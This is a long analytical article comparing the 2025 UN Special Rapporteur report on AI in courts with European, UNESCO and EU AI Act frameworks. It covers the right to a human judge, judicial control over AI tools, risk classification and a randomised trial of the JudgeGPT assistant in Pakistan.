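# Margaret Satterthwaite's 2025 UN report on AI in courts, compared with other international frameworks

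## The UN report and the frameworks around it

Courts in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to translate documents, transcribe hearings and sort incoming cases, and some judges use it to summarise evidence or draft parts of a ruling. Since 2018, several international bodies have published rules or advice on these uses. Margaret Satterthwaite (2025) approached the subject through human rights law in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, her report to the UN General Assembly (A/80/169, dated 16 July 2025). She argues that judges should decide which AI tools courts adopt, and that nobody can have a fair and independent tribunal without access to a human judge.

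The UN report is not legally binding, and neither are most other texts on the same subject. The non-binding texts include an ethical charter from the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union) and guidelines from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The exceptions are the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty on AI, which binds the states that ratify it.

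### The Special Rapporteur's mandate

Satterthwaite is a professor of clinical law at New York University. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appointed her Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. Special Rapporteurs are independent experts who each report on one subject. They are not UN staff, receive no pay from the UN and serve for at most six years, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains in an overview of the system. The UN Commission on Human Rights created Satterthwaite's post in 1994 in response to growing attacks on judges, lawyers and court officials, according to NYU Law's *UN Human Rights Council appoints Margaret Satterthwaite ’99 as a special rapporteur*.

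Satterthwaite (2024), in *Remarks of Margaret Satterthwaite*, described her role to a meeting of the International Association of Judges. She writes to governments and others about individual complaints, and the letters end in a public statement of her concerns. Each year she visits about two countries, by government invitation only, and writes two thematic reports, one for the Council and one for the General Assembly. She called this "soft power". She cannot order a court to stop using an AI tool or force a ministry to explain how one works.

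The UN Human Rights Council asks little of governments in *Mandate of Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers* (2023), the resolution under which Satterthwaite wrote the UN report. It "urges" them to supply information, answer her letters without undue delay and "consider implementing" her recommendations. The Council renewed the mandate at its session of June and July 2026, according to IBAHRI's *key takeaways from the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council* (2026), a summary by the International Bar Association's human rights institute. Satterthwaite still held the post at that session.

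### How she prepared the report

Satterthwaite told the judges' association in October 2024 that AI would be her subject for the following year. A public call for input followed, addressed to states, national human rights institutions, international organisations, civil society, scholars and other interested parties, according to the European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA, 2025), which published its own reply. The Advocates for Human Rights, a non-profit, listed the deadline as 2 May 2025. The governments of Colombia, Latvia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Spain, the Supreme Court of Brazil and the Paris Bar were among those that sent submissions.

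The International Association of Judges' *On line meetings with the UN Special Rapporteur* (2025) describes four online meetings that Satterthwaite held with judges alongside the written round. She met judges from ten Latin American countries on 24 April and from seven countries in Europe and North America on 29 April. The session for Asia and Oceania, on 1 May, included delegates from Kazakhstan, Mongolia, New Zealand, the Philippines and Taiwan. On 2 May the Africa Judges and Jurists Forum hosted participants from at least six African countries and representatives of the African Court and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The judges liked AI for translation and transcription, but complained about a lack of rules and small training budgets. They broadly agreed that AI could not replace a judge's work. Satterthwaite also consulted UNESCO experts and a group of developers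 who build legal tools for the public.

Meetings of this kind provide limited evidence. In the Latin American session, each delegate had five minutes to describe a whole country, which is enough to learn what worries judges and which tools they have come across, but not how well the tools work. Satterthwaite used published studies for error rates and bias, but many of her examples of useful tools rely on claims by the governments that run them or the organisations that built them. The association's account mentions no judge from China, and her passage on Chinese courts relies on a 2021 law journal article by Rachel Stern and colleagues. The exercise was also quick, with the report dated fewer than eleven weeks after the last consultation.

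### The structure of the report

Satterthwaite begins with the law, chiefly Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. She then discusses three subjects: access to justice, equality and fair trial, and judicial independence. For each, she describes an existing problem, how AI could help and the pitfalls. She covers both predictive AI, which forecasts events from patterns in data, and generative AI, which produces text or images on request. She leaves out the regulation of lawyers' own use of AI, saying that bar associations have studied it extensively.

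The problem in access to justice is that most people with a legal difficulty never get help. In a 2019 survey that Satterthwaite cites, 49% of respondents had faced at least one legal problem in the previous two years, and fewer than a third of those had sought advice. AI can put rulings into plain language or answer questions by phone. Podus, a Nigerian WhatsApp tool, offers free legal first aid in three major local languages, with voice prompts for people who prefer listening to reading. She also lists wrong answers, missing data and cost as drawbacks. One assistant deals only with housing repairs in New York City, yet its developers needed five people and 13 months just to gather and digitise the legal material. Some states told her they had switched off chatbots because too few people used them.

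The part on equality and fair trial deals with court administration and the balance between the parties. Using AI for translation, transcription and faster sorting of cases could shorten delays. It could also help legal aid lawyers. In one field study, 90% of the legal aid professionals who received free AI tools reported that they got more done. But the best legal research tools are expensive, so large firms may gain most, and prosecutors sometimes rely on AI-generated evidence that the defence cannot test. Satterthwaite also describes a divide between states, as only 32 countries host the powerful data centres that developers of complex AI need.

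In the third part she discusses judges who use AI in their own work, whether under an official policy or on their own initiative. They can save time on summaries, searches and grammar, but they risk automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without examining it, and may lose skills over the years. Governments and vendors could also gain influence over rulings through the tools they supply.

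Satterthwaite sorts uses of AI by the right they affect, so the same technology can appear under more than one heading. Software that predicts rulings, for example, raises a problem of equality when a rich litigant uses it to pick a favourable court, and one of independence when a judge sees the prediction before deciding. The report ends with recommendations, mainly for states and judiciaries, with a few for prosecutors, bar associations and companies.

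### The European texts and the Secretary-General's report

The oldest of the neighbouring texts is the CEPEJ Charter. CEPEJ, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, is a body of the Council of Europe, and it adopted the Charter in December 2018. In its presentation note CEPEJ (2018) addressed the text to private legal technology companies as well as to public bodies, lawmakers and the legal professions. The five principles, as listed in the Council of Europe's *CEPEJ European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence*, are:

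1. Respect for fundamental rights: the design and use of AI tools must be compatible with them.
2. Non-discrimination: tools must not create or deepen discrimination between individuals or groups.
3. Quality and security: developers should use certified sources, work in multidisciplinary teams and keep the technical environment secure.
4. Transparency, impartiality and fairness: outsiders must be able to understand and audit the way a tool processes data.
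5. "Under user control": users must be informed and remain in charge of their choices.

CEPEJ wrote these with the automated processing of court decisions in mind, four years before ChatGPT was released. In December 2025 it adopted a separate text for generative AI, the *Guidelines on the use of generative artificial intelligence for courts* (2025). Another Council of Europe body, the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), has been preparing an opinion on AI in judicial decision-making. The CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026) contains the national replies gathered for that opinion.

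The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, is binding law across the European Union. It covers AI in general and classifies some tools that assist judges as high-risk. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, also of 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Article 4 requires the parties to keep the use of AI consistent with their human rights obligations. Article 5 requires measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, and explicitly mentions judicial independence and access to justice. Satterthwaite counted 16 signatory countries in July 2025, several of them outside Europe, but a country must ratify the convention to be bound by these duties.

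A year before Satterthwaite's report, the UN Secretary-General covered AI in courts in A/79/296, a 2024 report to the General Assembly on human rights in the administration of justice.

### UNESCO's survey and Guidelines

UNESCO has produced the most material on AI for courts. In 2022 it asked governments and judicial actors what they needed, and 90% of the 32 African countries in one survey wanted help training their judiciary. In response, UNESCO published the *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary* in 2023 as teaching material for judges, prosecutors, other public lawyers and the institutions that train them.

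Between September and December 2023 UNESCO ran another survey, this time on whether "judicial operators" used AI themselves. In the introduction to its draft guidelines, UNESCO (2024) reported the survey's widely cited finding that 44% of respondents were "already using AI tools such as ChatGPT for work-related activities", but only 9% said "their organizations had issued guidelines or provided AI-related training".

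Others have changed what the second figure, 9%, describes. Satterthwaite gives it as the share whose organisation had issued guidelines, leaving out training. UNDP, the UN's development agency, writes that 9% "have received any institutional training or guidance". A later UNESCO release gives it as the share of operators who had received training or had access to guidelines of any form. In the original wording, the 9% describes what employers provided. A judge whose court offered nothing could still have taken a course elsewhere, such as UNESCO's online course on AI. Nearly 6,000 people had joined that course by May 2024, according to a UNESCO official in the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024).

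The 44% is not an estimate of the share of the world's judges who rely on AI. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) gives details of the survey, which Juan David Gutiérrez, a Colombian academic, helped UNESCO design and run. UNESCO sent it to its own network, and 563 people in 96 countries replied, fewer than six per country on average. They included prosecutors, lawyers and legal researchers as well as judges and court staff. Half of those who had used AI at work had done so only once or about once a month. When Gutiérrez presented the results, he said that the most common answer to the question about chatbots was that people did not use them for work. The survey is also three years old, and ChatGPT had been public for about a year when it was run. *AI and Gender in the Judicial System* (Diaz-Morales, 2025) notes that UNESCO did not analyse the answers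 by gender.

UNESCO's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) grew out of this survey. Gutiérrez wrote the first draft, outside experts commented on it in two rounds, and in August 2024 UNESCO opened a third draft to public comment, in English only, until 5 September. UNESCO planned to publish the final version that November but took a year longer. The finished Guidelines were announced on 3 December 2025, one day before their official launch in London.

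UNESCO's draft guidelines have thirteen principles, including the protection of human rights, proportionality, explainability, human oversight and consultation with the people a system may affect. The final version has fifteen, according to both Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) and Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025). The figure of thirteen still appears in some sources, such as Vellum's *Legal decision-making and the responsible use of AI in Africa*. At least one recommendation also seems to be new. The Argentine law firm Marval reports in *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts* that judicial authorities should periodically assess how their own members use AI, whereas the draft asked courts to evaluate the systems and their effects.

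Satterthwaite had already cited the Guidelines in July 2025, as a UNESCO publication of that year, and recommended that judiciaries consult them when writing their own rules. Courts had only the 2024 draft to consult for the next four and a half months.

In order of date, the texts compare as follows.

| Date | Text | Author | Addressees | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | CEPEJ Charter | CEPEJ | Companies, public bodies, lawmakers, legal professions | Non-binding |
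| 2023 | Global Toolkit | UNESCO | Judges, prosecutors, public lawyers, training institutions | Non-binding |
| Late 2023 | Survey of judicial operators | UNESCO | None (research) | None |
| June 2024 | AI Act | European Union | Providers and users of AI systems, courts included | Binding in the EU |
| August 2024 | UNESCO Guidelines, draft | UNESCO | Courts, judges and their staff | Non-binding |
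| 2024 | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | States that join | Binding once ratified |
| 2024 | A/79/296 | UN Secretary-General | General Assembly | Non-binding |
| July 2025 | UN report | Satterthwaite | Mainly states and judiciaries | Non-binding |
| December 2025 | UNESCO Guidelines, final | UNESCO | Courts and individual judges | Non-binding |

### What the UN report draws on

Satterthwaite draws on UNESCO, which helped organise her consultations, more than on any other body that writes rules for courts. She repeats the warning in UNESCO's toolkit that judges may end up explaining why they departed from a machine's answer instead of giving reasons for the decision. She uses UNESCO's survey to show that practice has developed faster than the rules, and UNESCO's Guidelines are the only international guidance on AI in courts that she recommends by name. She also spends a long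 paragraph on the Secretary-General's report, including its concern that judges might face reprisals for departing from an AI system's recommendation.

The European instruments get much less space. The Framework Convention has one paragraph, and the AI Act appears in one footnote as an example of general legislation that also applies to the justice system. That description is fair to the Act as a whole, but it omits the provision specifically on judges' tools, which UNESCO had quoted in its draft a year earlier. Satterthwaite is more interested in how judiciaries regulate themselves. She writes that general laws may supply a framework, but that it is "vital that judiciaries govern their own use of AI".

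That would have been a reason to cite the CEPEJ Charter, which is only about courts, but Satterthwaite does not mention it or explain the omission. She may have left it out because of its age or regional origin, although neither kept CEPEJ's work out of UNESCO's draft, which borrows a CEPEJ definition of generative AI and refers readers to CEPEJ's database of court tools.

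## Whether a judge must be human, and who chooses the tools

### The argument for a human judge

Satterthwaite derives the right to a human judge from the right to a fair trial, in four steps:

1. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a fair hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal.
2. The right to such a tribunal is absolute, so states may make no exceptions. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, took this view in its General Comment 32 of 2007.
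3. Independent judges decide without pressure or interference from anyone. Impartial judges keep personal bias out of their decisions and also look impartial to a reasonable observer.
4. A tribunal of this kind "requires access to a human judge".

She cites the Covenant, the General Comment and UN principles on the judiciary for the first three steps. The fourth is a single sentence that begins "The Special Rapporteur considers" and has no footnote.

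She gives her reasons later, and they come mostly from the judges she consulted. The judges agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions. Some said that family cases need sensitivity and an understanding of people. Others thought that criminal defendants keep their dignity only if a human determines their guilt, or that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. She also quotes the Supreme Court of Pakistan, which wrote in March 2025 that people see justice as legitimate when they believe "a fellow human" has heard them out and followed his or her conscience.

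The claim that AI cannot reason has held up least well. Current models write long legal arguments. The remaining doubt is whether their written reasons match the process that produced the answer, and people have the same doubt about judges. The argument from dignity, by contrast, does not depend on how good the software is.

### Whether fair trial law supports it

Article 14 of the Covenant does not use the word "human" to describe the tribunal. The Covenant dates from 1966, when nobody was proposing to replace judges with software. Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, makes the same point about the similar guarantee in Article 6 of the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. The drafters assumed a human judge and saw no need to say so. That assumption could be part of the right or merely a fact about courts at the time.

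Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, also concludes that courts need a human element, but his reasoning undermines Satterthwaite's. He thinks an AI judge could in theory be independent and impartial. He argues that independence requires protection from interference, not a mind free of all influence, since education, background and prejudice "programme" human judges too. Experts can inspect a training dataset but not a judge's mind.

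Górski sees the obstacle as fairness, a separate part of the same right. The European Court of Human Rights expects courts to conduct "a proper examination of the submissions, arguments and evidence". He doubts that AI can weigh evidence that nobody could have predicted, or keep up with social attitudes. In a free speech case, for example, a court may have to decide whether an insult went beyond the generally accepted limits of exaggeration. He also doubts that AI could tell when judges should step in because the other branches of government have failed. He makes an exception for simple orders to pay undisputed invoices.

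Farooqui cites Górski for the view that an algorithmic court could never be truly independent and impartial, but Górski wrote nearly the opposite. The mistake matters here because Satterthwaite bases the right to a human judge on those two qualities. The words "fair hearing", in the same article of the Covenant, may give her stronger support. But Górski, writing in 2023, limits his conclusion to AI "in its current state of development", so his version of the argument could stop applying as AI develops.

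Zou and Lefley (2025), in *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, read Article 6 in the light of human dignity, which they take to include protection from dehumanisation. On this reading, a litigant before a machine risks not being heard, or not being subject to human judgement or empathy, however accurate the machine becomes. In its 2025 guidelines on generative AI, CEPEJ argues that only humans should rule on whether a law is constitutional, even if AI becomes capable of it, because such rulings affect how citizens have chosen to govern themselves. Neilson (2026), in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, reports that Chief Justice Peter Quinlan of Western Australia asked AI to rewrite his favourite poem as song lyrics, then suggested that AI's lack of conscious experience could make law "inhuman".

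One argument for AI judges is that human judges are inconsistent, sometimes biased and often slow. The International Bar Association's *AI in Pakistani courts of law* accepts that AI can judge simple disputes and minor misdemeanours, but keeps human judgment for matters such as child custody and criminal punishment. Farooqui replies that judges must explain themselves and face appeal or discipline, and that people may reject even a correct decision if the process seems remote. He concedes that if AI came to reason as well as people do, human review would become "a very symbolic formality", though worth keeping for the sake of trust. This is a large concession, because a symbolic review would give litigants little protection, and would make some decisions worse if the human sometimes overruled a better machine.

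Satterthwaite leaves some room for automation. Her examples of promising uses of AI include states that are trying or considering automated decisions, supervised by a human judge, for high-volume cases such as air passengers' complaints. She also cites Brazil, with more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, as a country where many people think a tool that speeds up adjudication is worth the risk. Elsewhere she urges caution, because someone with a small claim may depend heavily on the money. If the right to a human judge is absolute, a backlog cannot outweigh it. These passages are consistent only if a supervising judge, or a judge available on request, counts as "access to a human judge", and she does not say whether either does.

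### Deciding, reviewing and user control

Writers on this subject often treat human decision, human review and user control as the same idea. Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for unpaid rent. With human decision, a judge examines the evidence and reaches the result, perhaps using AI to search the file. With human review, software proposes a result and a judge approves, changes or rejects it. With user control, whoever uses the tool understands it and can ignore its output. That user might be a judge, a clerk or the landlord's lawyer, so user control does not determine who decides the case.

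| Text | Operative words | Closest idea |
|---|---|---|
| UN report | "requires access to a human judge" | Human decision, possibly only on request |
| CEPEJ Charter | "under user control" | User control |
| UNESCO Guidelines | "human oversight" | Human review |
| AI Act, recital 61 | "final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity" | Human decision |
| CEPEJ guidelines, 2025 | "effective access to a human judge is always guaranteed" | Human decision, with review and user control added |

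On small claims, Satterthwaite writes that litigants should not "be required to forfeit the right to human adjudication". This wording seems to let them give up that right voluntarily, for instance to get a faster decision. UNESCO's term, "oversight", is looser because a court could oversee a system by checking samples of its work without a judge deciding each case.

The AI Act's clearest words about judges are in a recital, a passage that explains the purpose of an EU law without creating duties. The binding article on human oversight is closer to human review. Farooqui treats the recital as a mandate, and his definition of the right covers decisions "made or superintended" by human judicial officers, which again merges decision and review. The legal profession was calling for human judges well before the UN report. Farooqui quotes the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which in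 2021 called for a guaranteed right to a human judge "at all stages of the proceedings". The council later helped Satterthwaite organise her consultations.

CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines are the most detailed of these texts. Under them, judges should not delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI, and should thoroughly review any output before using it. They should be able to opt out of AI suggestions, and must not be made to justify departing from one. CEPEJ also asks developers not to design court models to be as persuasive as possible. In *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (2026), Kralik, a retired judge, sets a practical test for whether a human made the decision, and it is at least as strict. Kralik thinks judges must personally read the key pleadings and evidence, assess credibility, and write the essential parts of the ruling.

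### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Satterthwaite doubts that having a human in the loop will always leave the decision to the judge. Tools meant only to assist can change the outcome. A summary that plays down a piece of evidence may lead the judge to disregard it, and software that rewrites a judgment for clarity may alter its legal meaning.

Satterthwaite calls the usual safeguard, having judges check AI output, "the myth of verification". Judges cannot easily tell whether flawed or discriminatory data shaped an opaque system's output. Automation bias makes them less likely to check, particularly when a tool predicts an outcome or scores a risk and seems scientific. Over time, judges who rely on AI may also lose the research, drafting and reasoning skills they need to spot its mistakes. Judges from common law countries asked her whether the law would stagnate if AI kept repeating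 old patterns. Those from civil law countries, where past rulings usually carry less formal weight, worried that AI would follow precedents too closely, including foreign ones.

Legal AI tools make errors often enough that their output needs checking. Satterthwaite cites a June 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Newer tools may well make fewer errors, but the problem would remain, because people find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens.

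Checking an AI summary can also take up most of the time it saves. In an invented example, a judge has 300 pages of evidence, which would take five hours to read at a page a minute. An AI summary takes ten minutes to read, an apparent saving of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The summary contains 40 factual statements with page references, and checking each one takes three minutes, or two hours in all. These checks catch false statements but not omissions, so the judge also skims all 300 pages at half a minute each, which takes another two and a half hours. The total is now 4 hours and 40 minutes, only 20 minutes less than reading everything. Skipping the skim would save almost three hours, but the judge wouldn't find facts the summary left out.

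Some tasks are easier to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), researchers at Stanford and the University of Chicago tested an assistant for cases where the defendant has not responded to the claim. It compares the filings with a fixed list of legal requirements and shows the quotes and tables behind each recommendation. In a study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. On requirements that involved extensive document searches, the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

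This result is good evidence that checking does not always cancel the benefit, but the task was a favourable one. The reviewers knew in advance which facts to look for, which made omissions easier to notice than in an open-ended summary. The students also had more time and resources than court staff. Satterthwaite's recommendation that judiciaries should consider whether and when checking is feasible fits this result better than her heading about a myth.

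### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

When Satterthwaite wrote her report, a randomised trial of an AI assistant for judges was under way in Pakistan, and she hoped it would measure both productivity and the quality of rulings. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash published results in *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026). Their tool, JudgeGPT, is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Before answering, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, and it cites the passages it finds in footnotes that judges can open.

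The trial covered 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on using it, with six 90-minute lectures and practice in checking its answers.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges received only the general course.

The groups are uneven because the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, wanted more of them to have the tool and the specific training.

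Training greatly affected how much judges used the tool. Judges given the specific course sent about 212 more prompts each than the group without access, and those given the general course sent about 25 more. Districts with more trained judges also closed more cases. A district where about 20% of judges had the tool and the training closed an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases fell by less than 1%.

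The researchers also used an AI model to pick the better of two rulings by the same judge, one written before the course and one after. The model picked the later ruling in about 59% of comparisons for the group with specific training, against 42% for the group without JudgeGPT. As a check, the researchers compared the model's picks with the pooled view of two Pakistani lawyers. The two matched about 71% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

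The result on closed cases is weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests. It compares districts, because the court records do not identify individual judges, and it uses only the first wave of training, in spring 2024. The two smaller groups took their courses in 2025, after the records end in December 2024, so the 6.3% reflects the tool and the training together, and their separate contributions are unknown. The AEA RCT Registry, where the researchers registered their plans, also records a new random assignment in April 2024, after JudgeGPT attracted interest from judges who had not signed up. The researchers had helped to build the tool they evaluated. Reversals on appeal, a better test of quality than the number of appeals, will take years to appear.

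The chat logs are more relevant to the right to a human judge. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges asked JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order, with little input of their own. A human judge formally decided every one of those cases. The published results do not show how often judges caught a wrong answer, so it is unclear whether automation bias affected the rulings. The results suggest that training helps, since it moved judges towards editing and summarising and away from open-ended legal questions, where made-up answers are more likely.

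### Who decides which tools courts adopt

Satterthwaite's second main claim is that judges should decide whether courts use AI, and which tools. The scope of this claim varies within the UN report. One recommendation covers all AI "in judicial systems", while another passage covers only innovations that might affect judges' decision-making. For case management tools, she asks only for "judicial supervision". The narrower version is easier to defend, since judges have no obvious claim to choose a court's payroll software. But she also warns that assistance and interference are hard to tell apart, which is a reason to give judges a say over more tools.

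Her main reason is that a government could use a tool to control judges without giving them orders. Her example is China, where courts have adopted AI with the stated aim of making rulings more uniform. The tools monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, and this rewards judges for conforming to the model's output. The International Bar Association describes a less threatening use in Hangzhou, where in 2019 a court used software called Xiao Zhi 3.0 to help combine the cases of ten people who had defaulted on bank loans, and reached a decision in 30 minutes.

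China is a difficult case for both of Satterthwaite's claims. Farooqui finds that the Chinese approach keeps the final word for a human judge, so having a human judge is not enough to make a court independent. And if courts themselves bring in the monitoring, letting "the judiciary" choose the tools does not protect a trial judge from senior judges. Satterthwaite writes that judges' control should protect "individual and judiciary-wide independence", but does not explain what happens when the two conflict. CEPEJ's right to opt out of AI suggestions gives the individual judge more protection on this point.

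She is also concerned about the companies that supply AI. Few firms sell advanced AI, so a court may come to depend on one supplier, which can then raise prices or restrict access to the court's own data. Suppliers may also treat their training data and methods as trade secrets, leaving judges unable to assess the risk of error or bias.

None of the other frameworks gives judges the choice as plainly as Satterthwaite does:

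- **CEPEJ Charter:** it has duties for both the makers and the users of tools, but does not reserve the choice of tools for judges.
- **CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines:** one paragraph puts all technology and data under the judiciary's exclusive control. Another accepts control by "judicial authorities or governmental entities", and the summary names the public authority that runs the judiciary's IT, which in some countries is a ministry.
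- **UNESCO Guidelines:** the draft left it to courts themselves to evaluate their systems, which comes closest to Satterthwaite's position.
- **AI Act:** it divides duties between the suppliers of a system and the bodies that use it, and leaves each country to settle whether a judge or a minister picks the product.

CEPEJ also wants procedural law to determine in advance when courts use AI, so that judges need not switch it on themselves. In practice, this leaves much of the decision to legislators and is hard to reconcile with the judge's right to opt out.

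One objection is that judges are poorly placed to buy software. Many lack the expertise. Before the Pakistani trial began, only about 25% of participating judges knew any large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Courts also often depend on a ministry or parliament for money, and judges do not answer to voters for how they spend it. IPRI (2025), a policy institute in Islamabad, proposes that an oversight board of judges, technologists, ethicists and civil society representatives approve and monitor every AI application in Pakistan's courts. According to CW Pakistan, the country's Supreme Court preferred to start with existing judicial bodies and recommended that the National Judicial (Policy Making) Committee write guidelines with the Law and Justice Commission.

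Satterthwaite recommends addressing the lack of expertise through training and consultation with technologists, lawyers and the public. She wants courts to run pilots and to ask suppliers what assumptions and data lie behind a tool. For accountability, she recommends publishing key information about each system, so that people can challenge it in court and civil society can monitor it. She does not list what counts as key information, and a supplier's claim to trade secrets could leave little to publish. Her answer on money is the least developed. She asks states to fund the judiciary's work on guidelines, but a court that is free to choose its tools and has no money to buy them can only refuse the ones it is offered.

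JudgeGPT shows how much a judiciary can do to develop its own AI tool, although the underlying model came from OpenAI. Pakistan's judicial academy developed the tool with university researchers, tested it before release and trained the judges who used it, with support from a Supreme Court justice.

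## Which court uses of AI count as risky

If a court in the European Union introduced JudgeGPT, the AI Act would probably classify it as high-risk, because judges use it to interpret the law and draft orders. The Act classifies tools mainly by their intended purpose. The CEPEJ Charter grades a list of uses from encouraged to strongly discouraged, while Satterthwaite asks states to weigh each use against the problem it would solve.

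### The AI Act's test

The Act lists its high-risk uses in *Annex III*. Point 8(a) covers tools meant for a court, or for someone acting on its behalf, that help it research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the test. (The Commission is the EU's executive and has no connection with CEPEJ.) The test comes down to five questions:

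1. Who will use the system? Point 8(a) covers courts and people working on their instructions, sometimes including court-appointed experts. It leaves out the parties, their lawyers and the experts they hire.
2. What will it do? Helping a judge interpret facts or law is enough, and so is helping to apply the law. Simply retrieving documents is not.
3. Is the task purely administrative? *Recital 61* excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect individual cases, such as anonymising judgments.
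4. Does an exception in Article 6(3) apply? There are four, for systems that do not materially influence the decision.
5. Does the system profile people? Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour or judge their reliability. A system that falls under point 8(a) and profiles people is always high-risk.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives court examples for three of the exceptions. The example for detecting patterns comes from the draft guidelines.

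- Narrow procedural task: extracting the names of parties and witnesses so that staff can send summonses.
- Improving finished human work: proofreading a judgment without changing its content.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions: comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, with a person reviewing any differences.
- Preparatory task: sorting a new claim as a contract or inheritance case.

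A sorting tool that also recommends whether a claim is admissible loses the exception, even if court staff review the recommendation. In the EU, a tool like VICTOR, which speeds up admissibility assessments at Brazil's Supreme Court, could lose the exception for this reason. Satterthwaite reports that VICTOR takes a couple of seconds to do what takes a person 44 minutes on average.

According to the European Commission, providers cannot avoid the high-risk label just by adding a human reviewer or splitting a tool into parts. For example, a module that groups similar claims might be exempt by itself, but if it feeds another module that suggests text for the ruling, the whole system is high-risk.

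The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that consultation would run until 23 July, with adoption planned by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that even the final text will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court in Sofia has already asked the Court of Justice whether software used by a court expert is a high-risk system, according to EU Law Radar, a site that tracks such cases.

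The test has a gap when judges use AI on their own initiative. The provider defines a system's intended purpose, and may never have intended a general chatbot for judges. If a judge pastes a case file into the chatbot and asks for a draft ruling, it might still not count as high-risk. Under Article 25, a court that gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, but this is hard to enforce when the court does not know which AI tools its judges use. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) calls the unauthorised use of public AI tools in courts "shadow AI".

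### Duties, enforcement and dates

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers and users have extra duties. Under Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, a provider must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life and use suitable, representative data;
- build in automatic logging and give users clear instructions;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure.

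A court that uses the system is a "deployer", with duties mainly under Articles 26 and 27. It must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the system. It must tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Before first use, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights. A court that builds its own tool has both sets of duties.

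National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. For justice systems, Article 74 requires each country to give this role to its data protection authority or a similarly independent body, and bars that body from interfering with judicial work. However, the provider first decides for itself whether an exception applies, and a company selling to courts has an obvious incentive to decide that one does.

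The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one of these standards, on quality management, as published. Most of the Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025.

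### The Charter's grades and Satterthwaite's weighing

An appendix to the CEPEJ Charter sorts uses into four grades:

- Encouraged: better search of case law, public access to legal information, and data tools for managing courts.
- Possible with considerable precautions: compensation scales in some civil disputes, online dispute resolution, and algorithms that show investigators where crimes happen.
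- Only after further research: profiling judges and predicting rulings.
- Only with extreme reservations: profiling individuals in criminal cases, and holding each judge to the mass of other judges' decisions.

The grades are easy to use but date from 2018, so they do not cover a chatbot that drafts judgments.

Satterthwaite asks states to consult widely and consider simpler solutions before comparing a tool's risks and rewards with the problem the court faces. She does not give a general list of risk levels, but she recommends particular caution with case management tools and with contracts that let companies charge for services or profit from court data. Under this approach, states can take account of a backlog like Brazil's, but two ministries could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

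| Use | AI Act, as the Commission reads it | CEPEJ Charter | UN report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching case law by keyword | Usually not high-risk | Encouraged | Saves time, but errors are a risk |
| Predicting a ruling for the judge | Probably high-risk | Only after further research | Risk of automation bias |
| Assigning cases by workload | Not high-risk | Not graded | Caution and judicial supervision |
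| Scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending | Banned or high-risk | Extreme reservations | Never a basis for prosecution or detention |

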